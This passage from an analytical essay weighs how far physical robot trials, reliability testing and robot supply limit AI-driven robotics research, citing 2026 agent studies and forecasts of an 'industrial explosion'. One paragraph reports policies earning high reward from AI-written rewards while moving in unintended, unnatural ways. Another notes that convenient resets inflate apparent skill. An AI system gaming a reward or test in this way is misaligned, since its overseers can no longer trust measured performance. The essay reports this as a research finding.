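| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

These tasks consist almost entirely of software work, such as reading the camera or writing a program to steer the robot. In the last step, by contrast, the robot has to bring the ball back by nudging it, noticing when it rolls off course, and adjusting the next nudge. People could do this with a hand controller after some practice. Opus 4.7 moved the robot behind the ball but controlled the nudges poorly and failed, as the teams' own programs had. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the hardware wasn't the obstacle.

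Suppose the ball task had also required 240 minutes of practice, regardless of who wrote the code. The whole job would then have taken the team with Claude 504 minutes and Opus 4.7 about 252. Opus 4.7 would have finished only twice as fast, even though it did the programming 22 times faster.

Two teams on one day are a small sample, and none of the tasks involved training a policy to control the robot's joints. The experiments are good evidence that setting up a robot will soon take people very little time. Anthropic left open how much repeated physical trials would limit progress.

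### Agents that run their own experiments

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving control of real robots to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. It used eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and an agent.

The agent first builds a test environment with help from people. It writes safety limits, a program that resets the scene, and a program that judges success. People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, which the agent uses to check the program that judges success. For pushing a pin into a hole, that program combines the pin's alignment in the image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force.

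After that, the agent works without help. It reads research papers, changes the training method, runs the robot, studies the results and tries again. Agents at different stations share code, so one can copy another's improvement. More stations made the work faster, but not in proportion:

| Task | Time with 1 robot | Time with 8 robots | Station-hours with 1 | Station-hours with 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
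| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Inserting a pin | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | over 1.5 | 5.3 |

With eight times as many robots, the team finished the block task 2.5 times faster but used about three times as many station-hours. In the speed-up formula, this corresponds to f = 69% and s = 8, which would limit the speed-up to 3.2 times, no matter how many robots the team added. Two fleet sizes are too few to establish such a limit, but Xiao and colleagues report that agents in larger teams spent more time summarising each other's work and less time running their robots. The language-model cost of reaching success also rose much faster than the time fell.

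The robots in these experiments often stood idle while an agent read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. The time agents spent on this work therefore partly limited the pace of research, and faster models would speed it up until the robots were busy all day. After that, the number of robot-hours would be the main limit.

Thinking during a task can use up robot time as well. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that write a control program in advance with agents that choose each command while the robot works. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41% when it wrote the program in advance and 88% when it chose commands live, but a live attempt took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 minutes for a finished program.

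All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues compared learned the block task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot, where friction and contact change from one trial to the next. One advantage of simulation is that an agent can save the moment before a difficult grasp and return to it repeatedly, which is impossible with a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical systems, cites a test with simulated robots in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 28% of tasks when it could use only the robot's sensors, and 53% when it could also return to saved moments.

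Automatic resets can mislead an agent about its skill. Li and colleagues warn that if resets restore only convenient starting positions, the robot never practises the situations in which its program most needs testing. In the SEAR experiments, the agents learned to reset five physical tasks and practised each for up to 12 hours. When an operator set up new scenes, the robots did worse than they had in practice.

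ENPIRE's headline result is 99% success, but it counts a task as done if the robot succeeds within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy with only a 44% chance of success on each try would reach 99%. They aren't independent, since the robot can respond to its last mistake, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. Still, a customer who needs the pin in the hole on the first try can't rely on the 99%.

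### What it costs to show that a robot is reliable

Even a perfect designer has to test the result. If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs enough flawless trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% or more therefore takes about 3,000 flawless trials:

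| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless trials | Robot-hours at 2 minutes each | Time with 100 robots |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 | 1 hour |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 | 10 hours |

A hundred robots can finish the 100 robot-hours in one hour, but this doesn't reduce the total robot time needed. Some faults also take longer than that to appear. A cable that frays after 500 hours of use will not fail on any of 100 new robots that each run for an hour.

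Testing usually takes more trials than this, because good policies often fail the test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim. An AI researcher that produced 20 promising versions and tested each one fully would use at least 2,000 robot-hours.

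Choosing between versions of a policy also takes many robot-hours. If one version succeeds 95% of the time and another 97%, a researcher needs about 1,500 trials of each, or another 100 robot-hours, to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% threshold for chance results. Faster thinking makes this problem worse because it produces more versions to compare.

Current experiments fall far short of these numbers. ENPIRE's agents aimed for 50 successes in a row when inserting pins, which would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. SEAR's agents could stop practising most tasks after ten successes in a row, but a policy that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of succeeding every time in any ten attempts. If the agent keeps practising, even that policy will eventually produce such a streak. These standards are reasonable for research, but meeting them doesn't show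 that a robot can work unattended.

The trials also need a reliable way to tell success from failure. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 AI systems for detecting failed robot actions reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. A system that was right 77% of the time on both would reject about 690 of 3,000 successful trials and accept 23% of the failures. Sensors built for one task can be much more accurate, but somebody has to build and check them. Simulated tests also have faults. An audit described in the survey found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks, and one model's score on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2% after the repairs.

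AI can reduce some of this testing time. If one package in 10,000 has a torn corner, a developer can prepare 300 torn packages instead of waiting for them to turn up, and show in about ten robot-hours that the robot fails on fewer than 1% of them. Torn corners would then cause failures on fewer than one package in a million. An AI that was good at predicting such hazards could greatly reduce testing time, but random trials would still be necessary to find hazards nobody had thought of.

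The length of the task also matters. A parcel machine that handles a package every seven seconds completes 3,000 trials in under six hours of paid work, while a robot that takes ten minutes to clean a table needs 500 hours. Very reliable robots will therefore probably appear first in short, repetitive jobs, even if AI makes robots equally easy to program for every job.

### Learning more from each robot-hour

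The strongest evidence that robots can learn a skill from very little physical experience comes from SimEX. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, had a coding agent develop robot skills in three steps:

1. The agent builds a rough simulation from a picture of the workspace.
2. It invents tasks in the simulation, looks for weaknesses in its programs for seeing and moving, and repairs them.
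3. It runs the real robot once, corrects the simulation until it reproduces what happened, and tries several repairs there before the next real run.

The robot had five real practice runs at each task, about 10 minutes in all. It then succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts at moving plates into a bin, 8 of 10 at folding a towel and 8 of 10 at scanning and storing two objects. The best competing method succeeded in 3 of the 30 attempts. No one recorded any demonstrations, although a person reset the scene between practice runs.

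The robot learned a usable skill in those ten minutes, but that was too little time to show that the skill was reliable. At two minutes a trial, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% would take 600 times as long. As robots learn skills faster, testing could come to use most of the robot time.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a better language model learns more from the same number of trials. They repeated the scanning tasks with different models, using a second, separate simulator in place of the real robot:

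| Method | Success with GPT-5.5 | Success with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full SimEX | 67% | 82% |
| Repairs go straight to the robot, with no check in simulation | 55% | 55% |
| No practice in simulation beforehand | 13% | 11% |

With the full method, the newer model cut failures from 33% to 18% without any extra robot trials. Without simulated practice or simulated checks, it did no better than the old one. More intelligence seems to have helped only when the agent could test its ideas in simulation. This comparison covers one pair of models on one group of tasks, so the pattern may not hold generally.

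AI can also write the rewards for reinforcement learning. In Eureka, an early example, a language model proposes a reward, a policy is trained with it in simulation, and the model revises the reward using the training results. Xiao and colleagues note that this loop relies on thousands of simulated attempts a minute. Li and colleagues describe a later system, InterEvolve, whose rewards led to 86.5% success on simulated humanoid tasks, compared with 18.0% for a reward written by people. InterEvolve needed about two hours on one graphics processor for each group of tasks.

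But a policy can earn a high reward in a way that nobody wanted. In another study that the survey covers, people judged that nine simulated humanoids all moved unnaturally, even though they had scored well at walking or crawling with AI-written rewards. Results on real robots can also depend on which simulator the agents use for training. HARBOR is a system whose agents write the whole training setup. Its policies succeeded in 4 to 9 of 10 real attempts when trained in any of three simulators, but in only 0 to 2 of 10 when trained in a fourth. The policies from the fourth simulator had already done badly in simulation on three of the four tasks. AI-written rewards can remove a lot of programming and early practice, but the policies still need a final test on real robots.

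Much of this work is ordinary engineering. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that ran walking experiments for a simulated four-legged robot on four graphics processors. The agent worked on simulator start-up problems as well as research choices. Fixing such problems faster saves researchers' time but doesn't change how much a robot learns from an hour of practice.

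Simulated recordings can sometimes replace demonstrations altogether. In PyRUA-DataFarm, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, a coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from one real episode and writes a program that performs the task. A video model then makes the results look like camera footage. Policies trained on 100 of these simulated episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 real attempts, compared with 84 for policies trained on 100 teleoperated episodes. With a different tablecloth and coloured lights, the scores fell to 87 and 46. Setting up a task cost $21 on average in language-model fees, and each further episode cost $0.80.

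That directly challenges the idea that every useful episode needs a robot and an operator. But it covers only five tasks and depends on a simulator accurate enough for them. Materials that stretch, spill or tear in unfamiliar ways could still require many real recordings.

The same survey includes evidence that richer recordings make each trial more useful. Agents revised robot programs after seeing different reports of the same kind of attempt. Programs revised from the outcome alone succeeded 15.3% of the time in new layouts, while those revised from video and joint movements succeeded 54.2%. The researchers ran only one session for each combination of task and report, but the gap is large.

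Agents can also steer collection towards a policy's weaknesses. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), another survey, describes agents that compare failures with the existing data and recommend more recordings of weak parts of a task. But agents may not plan experiments well. Li and colleagues cite a simulated greenhouse study in which three low-cost models each ran a year of growing trials and did worse than a standard statistical search method. The models started the trials in two batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted.

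### How much intelligence is worth

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised this question more generally in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking how much additional intelligence helps, just as economists ask how much more a farm produces with one more worker or field. He expects the speed of the outside world, missing data, human institutions and physical laws to limit AI at first, but thinks AI will find ways around many of these limits over time. In biology, he predicts about ten times the usual rate of progress.

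By the speed-up formula, a tenfold gain is impossible if more than a tenth of the original time remains. Robotics projects that spend 40% of their time on robots would therefore have to shorten the physical work too to become ten times faster. SimEX suggests that this is possible for learning a skill. There is much less evidence that it's possible for proving reliability, because statistics determine the number of random trials needed, however clever the researcher is.

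Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI have been more doubtful about research as the main route to rapid change. In a 2025 essay, they argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. Research itself involves handling equipment and working with other people, so an AI that could do all of it could already do many other jobs.

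Some roboticists expect physical evidence to remain the bottleneck. Li and colleagues argue mainly that programs for robots are becoming easy to write, while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to get. They also cite an October 2026 survey, *Who Improves the Robot?*, which found no robotics work with independently verified recursive self-improvement, meaning a system that repeatedly makes itself better at improving. Goldberg, who doubts that general humanoid helpers are close, co-wrote ENPIRE. His doubt is compatible with ENPIRE's results, because its agents learned one narrow task at a time and needed a separate reset and success test for each.

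### Arranging more robot-hours

A developer can also collect the same amount of data faster. AI supervision could let one person look after more robots than the three to five that each human supervisor managed in AutoRT. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes Zero2Skill, in which a model checks camera images after each attempt and each reset, decides whether to continue or retry, and calls a person after a set number of retries. This works for problems the robot can fix with its own arms, but a person still has to fetch a cup from under the table or replace a worn gripper.

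Using AI to direct people could have a larger effect. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, imagine workers with cameras and microphones who receive constant advice from AI. They estimate that better individual performance would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. They expect this stage to come first because it needs no advances in robots.

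The advice could help data collection by telling people what to record and how, and the workers' cameras would also produce the first-person video that developers already buy. Teleoperation has less room to improve. Wuhan's robots produce usable data for about 27% of each shift, so even perfect organisation would raise output per robot by a factor of 3.7. Doubling the operators on a single shift would help only if the centre also doubled its robots.

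Davidson and Hadshar add that such productivity might mean less freedom. Constant monitoring would also raise the same consent problems that recording at work already does, on a much larger scale.

### Robots that build robots

The most ambitious argument against a lasting limit is that AI could multiply the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In their account, this loop follows a stage in which AI directs human labour, and it could eventually lead to machines that build at the scale of atoms.

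They estimate the first doubling time in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note gives these figures in billions, but the ratio is the same). If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

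The other method starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and is assumed to do six times as much work as a manual worker, because it works day and night with great skill. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so the robot's work would be worth $240,000 a year, and it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of quickly building new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human planning bring it back to about one year.

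These figures are uncertain, and the researchers call their note rough. They estimate a doubling time on the order of a year in the main text, but "a few years" in an appendix. The last doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also estimates about one year, using standard data on American industry. But Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their factory method, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

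The doubling time makes a big difference to robot data. Suppose developers start with 10,000 robots that each record 1,200 hours a year, and all the new robots collect data too:

| Time for the number of robots to double | Years to reach Goldberg's 877 million hours |
|---:|---:|
| 1 year | about 6 |
| 2 years | about 10 |
| 6 years | about 20 |

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They guess that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. They think the number could eventually double in days or weeks, partly on the grounds that fruit flies and rats reproduce that fast. Forethought's later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources. These claims about what physics might allow are too distant to help anyone plan data collection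 now.

A more immediate difficulty is that the one-year estimate begins when AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Robots would need most of the missing physical skills before they could run factories by themselves, so this loop can't supply the data that first teaches them those skills. Davidson and Hadshar partly accept this, since they give the expense of physical data as one reason the industrial explosion would start later than rapid progress in software. They also expect some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because experiments need physical equipment.

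Partial automation could still help before then. Factories with human workers can build more robots, and robots that can do a few factory jobs can make the next ones cheaper. AI is already designing robots. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), coding agents designed every robot, but the researchers built and tested all the physical ones and judged the results from video. Until robots can do that building and testing, the supply of new robots will depend on human workers and ordinary factories, even if AI finishes the designs much sooner.
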